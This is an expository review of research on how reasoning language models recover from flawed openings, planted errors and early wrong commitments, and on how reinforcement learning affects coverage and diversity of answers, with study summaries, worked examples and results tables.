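*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) calls the effect of a bad opening the "prefix dominance trap". The researchers had several reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, answer each AIME 2024 problem 32 times. For each model, they randomly picked ten wrong responses, each to a different problem that the model sometimes solved. They kept the first 15% of each response and drew 16 continuations from it. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the models started from scratch (19.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1).

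Ten openings per model is a small sample, but other experiments had similar results. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) also kept the first 15% of each response and generated eight continuations. It found that models still struggled after a bad opening when the researchers added "wait" or "however" to it. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model became less accurate as the failed opening grew from 100 to 1,600 tokens.

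Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed curves in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They used the 131 problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each problem and model, they took one wrong response and one correct response, cut each at every tenth of its length, and drew 32 continuations from each cut. The table shows the results for two versions of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

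| Version | From scratch | After 30% of a wrong response | After 30% of a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained further on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |

Accuracy kept falling as the wrong openings got longer. Still, after almost a third of a failed response, the original model kept about three-quarters of its usual accuracy. Nor did a good start guarantee success, since three in ten continuations from correct responses went wrong. The extra training made the model more accurate from scratch but less able to recover from a failed opening, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to recovery. (Kim and colleagues' own method, which trains models on failed openings, reduced the drop.)

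In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared good and bad openings without restarting the model from them. They defined the first step of a trace as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often introduces a new approach. They ended the reasoning there and made the model answer. On AIME problems, when this answer was wrong, the full trace was about 40% less likely to end correctly. They concluded that people have overestimated how well models correct themselves. But the early answer could be wrong because the first step was unfinished rather than mistaken, and this method doesn't separate the two cases.

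Some openings matter less. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) sampled 32 continuations from each token of a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. Continuations from the two responses had nearly identical success rates early on, but the rates diverged later. The first tokens usually restated the problem or set up the first step, which leaves little opportunity for error. By contrast, the first 15% of a 10,000-token trace is 1,500 tokens, which is enough to choose a method and partly carry it out.

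### What choosing failed traces does to the result

If researchers take openings from failed traces, the continuations are bound to be less accurate than fresh attempts, even if the model corrects mistakes well. Suppose a model starts half its attempts with a method that works 70% of the time and the other half with one that works 30% of the time. Fresh attempts then succeed 50% of the time. The weaker method accounts for 70% of the failed traces, so continuations from their openings succeed 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42% of the time. Continuations from the openings of successful traces succeed 58% of the time.

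More generally, let p be the success rate from scratch and v the variance in the chance of success across openings. An opening with a success rate of q turns up among the failed traces in proportion to 1 − q, so the averaging rule gives the following expected success rates:

- after a failed opening, p − v/(1 − p)
- after a successful opening, p + v/p.

Accuracy therefore has to drop, on average, if some openings lead to correct answers more often than others, so only the size of the drop is informative. On a problem that a model solves half the time, a 20-point drop requires openings to differ about as much as if half of them led to a correct answer 82% of the time and the other half 18% of the time. The prefix-dominance result is good evidence that the first 15% of a long trace can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that models fail to notice their mistakes, because the model may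 have started with a harder method rather than a mistake.

Liao and colleagues selected even more strictly for LaBoR, their benchmark of faulty first steps. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write the steps, then discarded any that already led to a correct forced answer and any from which that model or a 14-billion-parameter one went on to solve the problem. This left 53 problems with one bad opening each. Most of the eight models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower with the bad opening than with the question alone, a difference of two to six problems. These drops are smaller than the one in *Learning from Peers*, despite the stricter filter. One likely reason is that the models had little accuracy to lose on such hard problems, since even the best model solved only 47.2%.

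### One false step in sound reasoning

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, started from successful traces instead. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They interrupted each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and drew eight continuations. A model counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight were correct.

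Most models recovered from most changes nearly every time, though less often after early changes, and the smallest model recovered less often than the others. In a test at the 30% point, QwQ-32B recovered 99.3% of the time, an 8-billion-parameter model 94.0% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 65.3%. The two strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time after five successive wrong steps with reasoning between them.

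Recovery often took extra text. The table gives the change in trace length for the median model, leaving out the inserted text itself.

| Change to the trace | Change in length |
|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | +6% |
| A wrong step | +16% |
| Random characters in the last step | +18% |
| A false mathematical "fact" | +20% |
| The opening of an unrelated train of thought | +35% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
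| A paraphrase of the whole trace so far | −37% |

The median is a better guide than the mean here because one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after nearly every change, even when the inserted step was correct. The typical model wrote only a little more when correcting a wrong step than it did after a correct step by another model. Irrelevant text added far more length than false mathematics did.

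Paraphrasing the reasoning reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that this is because it removed expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in untouched traces expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences, but after a paraphrase it was under 8%. However, doubt was only slightly more common in traces that recovered, and paraphrasing also changes other features of the text. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step on the logic problems improved recovery by less than one point, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. Adding it after the opening of an unrelated train of thought improved recovery by up to 20 points.

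The choice of problems makes recovery more likely, because a model that solves a problem easily can redo the damaged part or ignore it. To measure this effect, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in tasks of varying difficulty. They took correct responses, altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table gives the share of planted errors that led to a wrong final answer.

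| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time when a number was changed in its reasoning on long arithmetic expressions, sixteen times the rate on school mathematics. The difficulty of the questions mattered far more than the kind or size of the error. Across Gemma's three sets of questions, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers more often (33.5%) than errors three-quarters of the way through (22.5%), which agrees with von Recum and colleagues.

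Some of these figures are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that 24% of those on BIG-Bench Hard had followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Much of the difference came from correct answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. A model that can barely solve a problem might also get it wrong after any change to its reasoning, and a harmless edit at the same point would show how often that happens. However, the wrong continuations reused words from the planted step more often than the correct ones did, so at least some of them had followed it.

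Gemma and Llama are not reasoning models, and the distilled model's lower rates suggest that reasoning training helps. But Jia and Mu altered the steps the distilled model wrote after its reasoning trace, so its results may not apply to errors inside the trace. Models without reasoning training can struggle to correct an error even after researchers locate it for them. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four such models solved fewer than 40% of problems with this help.

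### Right answers with the error left in place

A model can also recover from a mistake without correcting it in its trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a short opening for each problem that stopped right after an arithmetic mistake. Each model then continued reasoning from there, and a program graded the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

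In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continued from this error and ended its trace with ten eggs and $20. In its final answer, it redid the addition, got seven, and gave the correct total of $18.

Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did this in 55% to 78% of cases on school mathematics and 41% to 59% on MATH500. On the school problems, they corrected the error inside the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it much more often, in 43% of cases on school mathematics and 82% on MATH500.

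Phan and colleagues call this "hidden self-correction" and argue that the models detect the error internally. A simpler explanation is that the models solve the problem again while writing out the answer. To rule this out, the researchers hid the question, and the distilled models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases on school mathematics. But the trace still gave the number of eggs eaten and the number baked, so the model could redo the sum without the question. When the researchers ended the trace right after the slip, the same models recovered slightly more often, in 67% to 80% of cases. This fits the simpler explanation, since the model had less faulty working to copy.

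Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found a similar gap between the accuracy of the written reasoning and that of the answer. They trained models to solve planning puzzles by writing a complete record of their search. When a model restarted just before its first error, the new record was fully correct only 17% of the time, but the final plan worked 87% of the time. The puzzles often had several solutions, so an error in the record did not necessarily prevent the model from finding a plan that worked.

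### Planted errors and the model's own

Phan and colleagues also recorded results without planted errors. On school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model's trace reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of cases. The final answer was also wrong in 15.6% of cases but right in the other 1.9%, so the model recovered from about 11% of its own errors (1.9/17.5). The table gives the same calculation for all three distilled models.

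| Model size | Recovery from its own errors | Recovery from planted slips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 11% | at least 55% |
| 14 billion | 7% | at least 77% |
| 32 billion | 9% | at least 74% |

The recovery rates for the two larger models' own errors are based on only 0.5% of their answers, but the gap between these rates and those for planted slips is very wide. Part of the gap comes from another selection effect. A model's own errors tend to occur on problems that it misreads or finds hard, where a second attempt is likely to go wrong in the same way. A planted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 is one the model would almost never make itself. Recovery rates for planted slips therefore probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes.

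The model might also treat inserted text as not its own. Von Recum and colleagues found that even a correct step by another model could prompt a "Wait", after which the model checked the step and accepted it. Some of the checking after a planted error may therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar wording. But recovery rates changed little when a different model had written the rest of the trace. When the researchers swapped models at the 30% point, the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered 67.1% of the time on QwQ-32B's traces and 65.3% on its own. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1% of the time on the small model's traces and 99.3% on its own.

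It is also unclear whether a model can use an internal signal of its own error to correct it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished correct traces from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.95, although the models expressed nearly as much confidence in the wrong ones. They tried four ways of using this signal to correct the errors, including steering, and all four failed. Phan and colleagues had more success with planted errors. Steering Qwen3-4B along the average difference between activations from recovered and ordinary answers raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 77% to nearly 90%. On problems without planted errors, the gains were mostly small. The largest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a gain of one problem in 30. The two papers' results are compatible if planted errors are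 easier to fix than a model's own.

### Slips and poor approaches

Selection partly explains why the two kinds of experiment give conflicting results, but they also test different kinds of mistake. A slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 is false regardless of the steps around it, so the model can find it by redoing one line and correct it without changing the rest of the plan.

A poor approach may contain no false statements. Suppose a model has to count the ways to cover a 2-by-12 board with dominoes, and starts listing them one by one. There are 233, so it will probably miss some, but everything it has written so far is true, and checking each line would find no error. To recover, the model has to abandon the list and look for a rule that builds the count from smaller boards, but nothing in the text prompts it to do so.

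Studies of how reasoning traces fail are consistent with these findings. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), failures often began early and grew through steps that were each coherent with the last, though the model could sometimes still recover from the same point. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) gives an example from AIME 2025 in which Qwen3-4B's chance of success dropped at two tokens, neither of them at the calculation error. The chance rose again after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its reasoning.

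Li and colleagues' puzzles separate the two kinds of mistake unusually well. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions that used either breadth-first search, which explores all the nearby options before going further, or depth-first search, which follows one option as far as it goes. In eight attempts at each of 200 puzzles, the model found correct solutions by both methods for 189 of them. But within a single trace, it never switched methods before its first error. It may have learned this from its training examples, which never switched either. The early commitment to one method did no harm here, because both methods work. Most of the model's first errors were slips, such as recording an already visited position as new.

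Liao and colleagues report a large exception to the contrast between slips and approaches. They took the final write-up of a correct AIME solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer in the remaining working by 1 or 10. They gave this to the model as its first step, followed by "Alternatively". The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 94.8% when the answer was left correct. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

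This local slip usually went uncorrected, possibly because it came at the end of a finished solution, where no later step depended on it and exposed a contradiction. The smaller model also wrote only about 1,100 more tokens on average, which suggests that it often accepted the solution without reworking the problem. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 and still did badly. The recovery model described earlier uses a constant chance of recovery, but these experiments suggest that the chance depends on the problem, the kind of error and where it occurs.

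### Evidence from larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The main exception is Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was the best model on LaBoR and the only one whose accuracy did not fall after a faulty first step. This suggests that larger models may recover better, but the evidence comes from only 53 problems, with openings written by a much smaller model.

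Li and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on GPQA Diamond and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra found errors in the models' failed traces and wrote a minimal repair for each. The models then continued from just before the error, once with the repair and once without it. Across 2,478 errors, 5.9% of continuations were correct without the repair and 9.7% with it. The gain was 14.8 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1.6 on Humanity's Last Exam.

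Most of the errors looked like slips. When the researchers posed each faulty decision as a separate short question, the models got it wrong at least twice in four tries in only 16% of cases. Yet more than nine in ten traces still failed after the repair, so fixing one slip was rarely enough to reach the right answer. The models usually solved only 25% to 35% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, and many traces on those questions ran into further errors. Repairing the earliest error worked better than repairing one at random (18.2% against 11.3%), partly because the model had written less faulty reasoning by that point.

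The low success rate without a repair doesn't show that the earlier text kept the model from recovering, because fresh attempts at the same problems might have failed just as often. All 2,478 errors came from 93 problems chosen because the models had failed them at least once. The repairs were also imperfect. Of 11 checked repairs to the Qwen model's confirmed errors on GPQA Diamond, only six were correct.

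Outside researchers can't easily run these tests on the leading closed models. Liao and colleagues tried three, including OpenAI's o4-mini, but the companies' interfaces did not let them place text inside the reasoning trace. They had to put the faulty step in the user's message, where a model may read it as part of the question instead of as its own earlier work.

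## Studies that read and label finished reasoning traces

Researchers collect finished reasoning traces and mark where the model went wrong, changed direction or repeated itself. This lets them study the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The method needs no access to the model's activations, but the results depend on the labeller's judgement, and the labels can't show what caused the outcome.

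### How researchers check the labels

People can't read traces by the thousand, so a language model usually does the labelling. Researchers define the categories, split each trace into sentences or paragraphs, and compare the model's labels with people's on a sample. Two labellers will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model judged whether a trace had already taken a side within the first third of its analysis. They agreed on 87% of 99 traces. Kappa was 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. The human labellers saw only that first third, so the ending could not sway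 them.

How well labellers agree depends on what they are asked to label. Labellers in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) mostly agreed on whether a trace contained any backtracking (0.71) but often disagreed on how much. Three labelling models in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reached an agreement of 0.72, and they disagreed mostly over whether admitting an error counted as a correction or a change of strategy. Two human experts in *Learning How to Cube* (2026) named the main heuristic in each of 50 traces, and their kappa was only 0.37, lower than either expert's agreement with a model. *BiasTrace* (2026) dropped two categories, "missing logic" and "unresolved", because the kappa between the model's labels and people's was below 0.3.

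### Thinking traps

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest paragraph in each reasoning trace that contained a wrong commitment. They define this trap as a false assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that severely restricts the reasoning after it. Minor arithmetic slips don't count. They gave a labelling model, GLM-4.7, each trace and the correct answer. The model marked the trap and any later paragraphs that contained doubts about it, a check of it or another approach.

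Of 484 failed attempts at hard mathematics problems, 89% contained a trap. The share ranged from 80% for gpt-oss-120b to 93% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Traps tended to come early, with 44% in the first fifth of the trace. Two people reviewed 100 of the labels, with 93% agreement, but approving a proposed trap is easier than finding the same one independently.

Traps are also common in traces that reach the right answer. The dataset that Chen and colleagues built from four models includes 200 problems that exactly one model answered wrongly. It kept 591 traces for these problems, and 313 of them contained a trap. At most 200 of those 313 can have ended in a wrong answer, so in at least 113 the model escaped the trap and answered correctly.

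That dataset can't show how often failures involve traps, because Chen and colleagues removed 1,019 traces whose labels didn't fit their theory. In 406 of these, the model had supposedly never escaped its trap but still answered correctly. In another 343 it had escaped but still failed, and in 270 it had failed without a trap. The filtering explains why the dataset has a 100% trap rate on problems that no model solved. The 89% figure comes from a count that includes failures without traps, so the filtering did not produce it.

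To measure how hard a trap was to escape, they let the model continue 36 times from points after it. Early traps were easier to escape, with about 16% to 20% of continuations succeeding when the trap was in the first fifth of the trace and 10% to 11% when it was in the last fifth. When gpt-oss-20b restarted with the trap removed, it succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for its own later attempts at repair. The trap made recovery harder, but most attempts failed without it too, so many of these problems were probably too hard for the model.

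### Errors that lead to other errors

A trace can contain many errors, some of which follow from others. In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to link these errors into trees. For each error, the model works backward through the earlier errors, scoring each from 1 to 5 for how directly it led to the later one. The first to score at least 4 becomes the parent. An error with no parent becomes the root of a new tree.

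In the coat problem, "a fifth of £120 is £26" would be a root, and "£120 less £26 is £94" would be its child because it reuses the £26. Four experts scored 500 such pairs and agreed well (0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two labellers). The model agreed with them on whether to draw a link 94% of the time. This supports the links, but it doesn't test whether the marked errors were errors.

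Jiang and colleagues then corrected errors as they arose. When they fixed a descendant but not its ancestor, the ancestor led to another error within 15 steps in 84% of cases. When they fixed the root of a tree that had already formed, the tree ended up with 42% as many errors as in an identical run without the fix. The root experiment is stronger evidence because the 84% figure has no matched comparison to show how much fixing the descendant helped.

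Most of the marked errors can't have prevented a correct answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 6.9 trees with about seven errors per tree, or nearly 50 errors per solution, yet the model answered 61% of the problems correctly.

Models often solve a problem again after reaching a complete solution. The paper's best-known claim is that the first solution is usually the best. Jiang and colleagues report that in 93.7% of cases, the first solution was either the only correct one or more stable than the later ones. The table gives some of their results, excluding cases where both the first and later solutions were correct.

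| Model and test | First right, later wrong | Both wrong | First wrong, later right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 15.5% | 79.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 13.0% | 79.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 14.1% | 82.8% | 3.1% |
| 70-billion-parameter distilled model, GPQA Diamond | 21.2% | 77.9% | 0.9% |

Later solutions rarely corrected a wrong first one, and they were more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. It is less clear whether they changed the model's final answer. If they had always determined it, ignoring them would have raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 by about four points. When Jiang and colleagues stopped the model early to prevent later solutions, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The model may often have kept its first answer anyway, or stopping early may have made it miss some correct answers.

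The evidence on stability has a selection problem. When the researchers restarted correct solutions partway through, first solutions went wrong less than 1% of the time, while second, third and fourth solutions went wrong 15% to 22% of the time. But a model probably writes a fourth solution mainly on problems it finds hard, so the higher error rates may be due to harder problems.

### Premature commitment in puzzles

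In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the errors they labelled cause failure. They define premature commitment as adopting a provably wrong configuration and continuing with it for at least three steps. They used GPT-5-mini to label 750 of DeepSeek V3.2's traces on grid puzzles, 455 of which had failed.

For the causal test, the researchers gave DeepSeek V3.2 about the first 15% of a correct solution and introduced one kind of error. To simulate premature commitment, they replaced the whole opening with a path that was wrong from its first move but had not yet broken an obvious rule. They used 300 Bridges puzzles, which involve connecting numbered islands, and 300 Undead puzzles, which involve placing monsters among mirrors.

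| Error | Share of failed traces | Change in accuracy, Bridges | Change in accuracy, Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment | 32% | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| Repeating the same reasoning | 33% | −4.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Losing track of the board | 18% | −7.8 points | −11.7 points |
| Breaking a rule | 4% | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |

Repeated reasoning was as common as premature commitment, but its effect was not statistically significant on either puzzle. Rule-breaking was rare but did much more damage, so how often an error is labeled is a poor guide to how much it matters.

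The harm from a wrong opening depended on difficulty. On easy Bridges puzzles, accuracy was 92% with the correct opening and 94% with a wrong one. With a wrong opening, it fell from 82% to 43% on medium puzzles and from 32% to 8% on hard ones. The correct opening had not made the model more accurate than it was unaided, so losing a helpful start doesn't explain the drop.

The 32% figure is less reliable. GPT-5-mini was given the correct solution and instructed to look for a first move that differed from it, followed by at least three more steps. The label applied even if the model later backtracked, but trying a possibility for a few steps and then rejecting it is an ordinary way to solve a puzzle. Some of these puzzles may also have several solutions, in which case a move that differs from the supplied solution could still be right.

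### Dropping a good approach too soon

A model can also fail because it doesn't commit for long enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. They had one model split each trace wherever the approach changed, and two others judge whether each piece, or "thought", could have led to the correct answer. Their underthinking score is the average of

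1 − (tokens up to the end of the first promising thought)/(tokens in the whole trace)

over all wrong answers. A wrong answer with no promising thought scores zero. In their example, the first thought was promising and ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, giving a score of 0.946. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.65 on the hardest MATH500 problems, 0.59 on GPQA Diamond and 0.37 on AIME 2024.

Wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and changed thoughts 418% more often, so their average thought was about a third shorter. More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one promising thought. This figure is weak evidence, because the judges were given the correct answer and still misclassified 18% of the wrong thoughts in a test. If those errors were independent, a trace with six wrong thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one marked as promising. The chance rises with the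 number of thoughts, and the paper's example trace has 25.

Wang and colleagues also made models less likely to generate words such as "alternatively". This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 44.1% for one early reasoning model, but only from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

Later work partly supports them. *SmartSwitch* (2025), using a threshold of 100 tokens, also found more hasty switching on harder problems and in wrong answers. *ARBOR* (2026) found that dropping an unfinished approach mostly wastes tokens. The model returned to the abandoned approach in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, and usually still reached the answer by that approach or another.

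The exception was trying again after reaching a complete, correct solution. In *ARBOR*, between a sixth and a third of failed traces contained a correct solution, and most of these later settled on a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that later solutions can replace a right answer with a wrong one. But most attempts made after a correct solution were in traces that ended correctly, so trying again is not usually harmful.

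Studies of backtracking also seem to conflict on whether changing course helps. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined over a million traces from models with up to 8 billion parameters. About 6.3% contained a change of strategy, and these traces were usually less accurate. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that new hypotheses appeared on average 47% of the way through failed traces, compared with 35% in successful ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that isolated early backtracking was often compatible with success, while late clusters were associated with wrong answers. But *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that, among traces that already contained a detected failure, self-correction was associated with a recovery rate 39 points higher.

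These results are compatible if models backtrack mainly when something has gone wrong. Backtracking would then be more common in failing traces even if it made a correct answer more likely.

### One trace, two labels

Suppose a model counts the domino coverings of the 2-by-12 board from the earlier problem, this time by making an organised list. Lengthwise dominoes must come in stacked pairs, so the model sorts the coverings by the number of pairs.

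1. I will count the coverings with no pairs, then one pair, and so on up to six.
2. With no pairs there is 1, with one pair 11, and with two pairs 45.
3. Alternatively, there may be a rule that builds the count from smaller boards.
4. But only four cases are left, so I will finish the list.
5. With three pairs there are 84, with four 70, with five 20, and with six 1.
6. The total is 232.

A labeller who knows that the answer is 233 might blame line 4, where the model thought of a quicker method and rejected it. Another might call line 4 sensible, because the list was well organised and the remaining counting, though more than half of the total, needed only four short sums. The second labeller would instead blame a slip in line 5, where the count for five pairs should be 21. If the model had written 21, continuing with the same method would have given the right answer, and probably neither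 labeller would have called the model stubborn.

The published measures could also disagree. The trace doesn't meet Maniparambil and colleagues' definition of premature commitment, because the method was sound, but it could count as underthinking. If line 3 starts a new thought, the promising first thought ends after line 2, and with lines of equal length the underthinking score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. This high score would treat the first approach as abandoned, although the model finished it.

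Hindsight makes such disagreements harder to settle. The labelling models in the studies of traps, puzzles and underthinking all had the correct answer. This helps them find errors, but it also makes reasonable choices that failed look like mistakes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* hides the answer and the end of the trace, which reduces this problem but makes some errors harder to spot.

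Labels also record only what a model writes, and the probe experiments described earlier found that a written "wait" is a poor guide to when the model's favoured answer changes. A model can even write an explicit correction without fixing the mistake. When Jiang and colleagues inserted text telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error, 32% of its responses during the first solution and 64% during later solutions changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake. A labeller who counted phrases such as "I made a mistake" would record all of these as self-correction.

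## Comparisons of the spread of answers with and without reasoning

A model can lose options across traces as well as within one, by approaching a question the same way every time. Researchers measure this by sampling many answers to the same question and comparing them.

The cause is harder to establish. A reasoning model has had extra training and also writes a trace before it answers, and either could make its answers less varied. Researchers can test the effect of training by comparing the model with an earlier version that also writes out its working, and the effect of the trace by switching off reasoning in the trained model.

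### Coverage and variety

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

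1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over the problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 40% of the time and the second 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts | Coverage before training | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
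| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 61% | 50% |
| 16 | 91% | 50% |

The trained model is better for someone who asks once but worse for someone who can ask four times and check the answers. But a fall in coverage doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability. If it still solved the second problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts would include a solution only 15% of the time, while 256 attempts would include one 92% of the time.

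Coverage also doesn't measure how many different answers or methods a model produces. The Vendi score does. A program rates the similarity of every pair of answers from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical and puts the ratings in a square matrix. It then divides the matrix by the number of answers and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The result is an effective number of different answers, like the one used earlier for the coat problem. For sixteen answers, the score ranges from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are unrelated. If twelve are identical and the other four are copies of a single unrelated answer, the score is 1.8.

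### The coverage debate

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

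Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's higher coverage. The researchers read its traces for 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound trace for 24 of them. The difference in randomness between the two models' outputs explains only part of the gap. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained lower.

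Base models also write out their reasoning, so this comparison tests the effect of the training rather than the effect of writing out reasoning. The same paper contains good evidence that long traces don't have to reduce coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces had clearly higher coverage than its base model throughout the range tested.

Yue and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement learning adds no new ways of reasoning, because the base model could already produce the trained model's traces. Part of their evidence is that the base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems the trained model solved. They tested the claim more directly by measuring how probable the trained model's traces were under the base model, but they used only two problems with 16 traces each. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports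 a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond its ability.

Several replies accept that coverage can fall but dispute what this means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that training usually continues on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its coverage in 256 attempts is almost 100%. More training can make the answer more reliable, but it can hardly raise coverage on that problem, and it may make the model less likely to use other methods.

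The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Chance must account for some of the changes in both directions. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has only a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so the problem could seem to become solvable, or stop being solvable, with no change in the model. More convincing evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts and coverage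 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

That result is a little surprising because a problem the model never solves provides no successful trace to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes. Training on such problems can still make the failed approaches less likely and others more likely.

Longer or larger training runs don't always reduce coverage either. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues have argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, coverage in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. Early training may therefore let a model solve new problems, even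 if later training mostly makes known solutions more reliable.

### Solutions the model no longer starts

Coverage figures don't show where in a trace the alternatives disappear. To find out, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, the arithmetic game described earlier, because a program can list every solution to a problem. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model over the course of reinforcement learning. The last column gives the average share of a problem's solutions that the model found in 320 attempts.

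| Training step | Single-attempt accuracy | Coverage in 256 attempts | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
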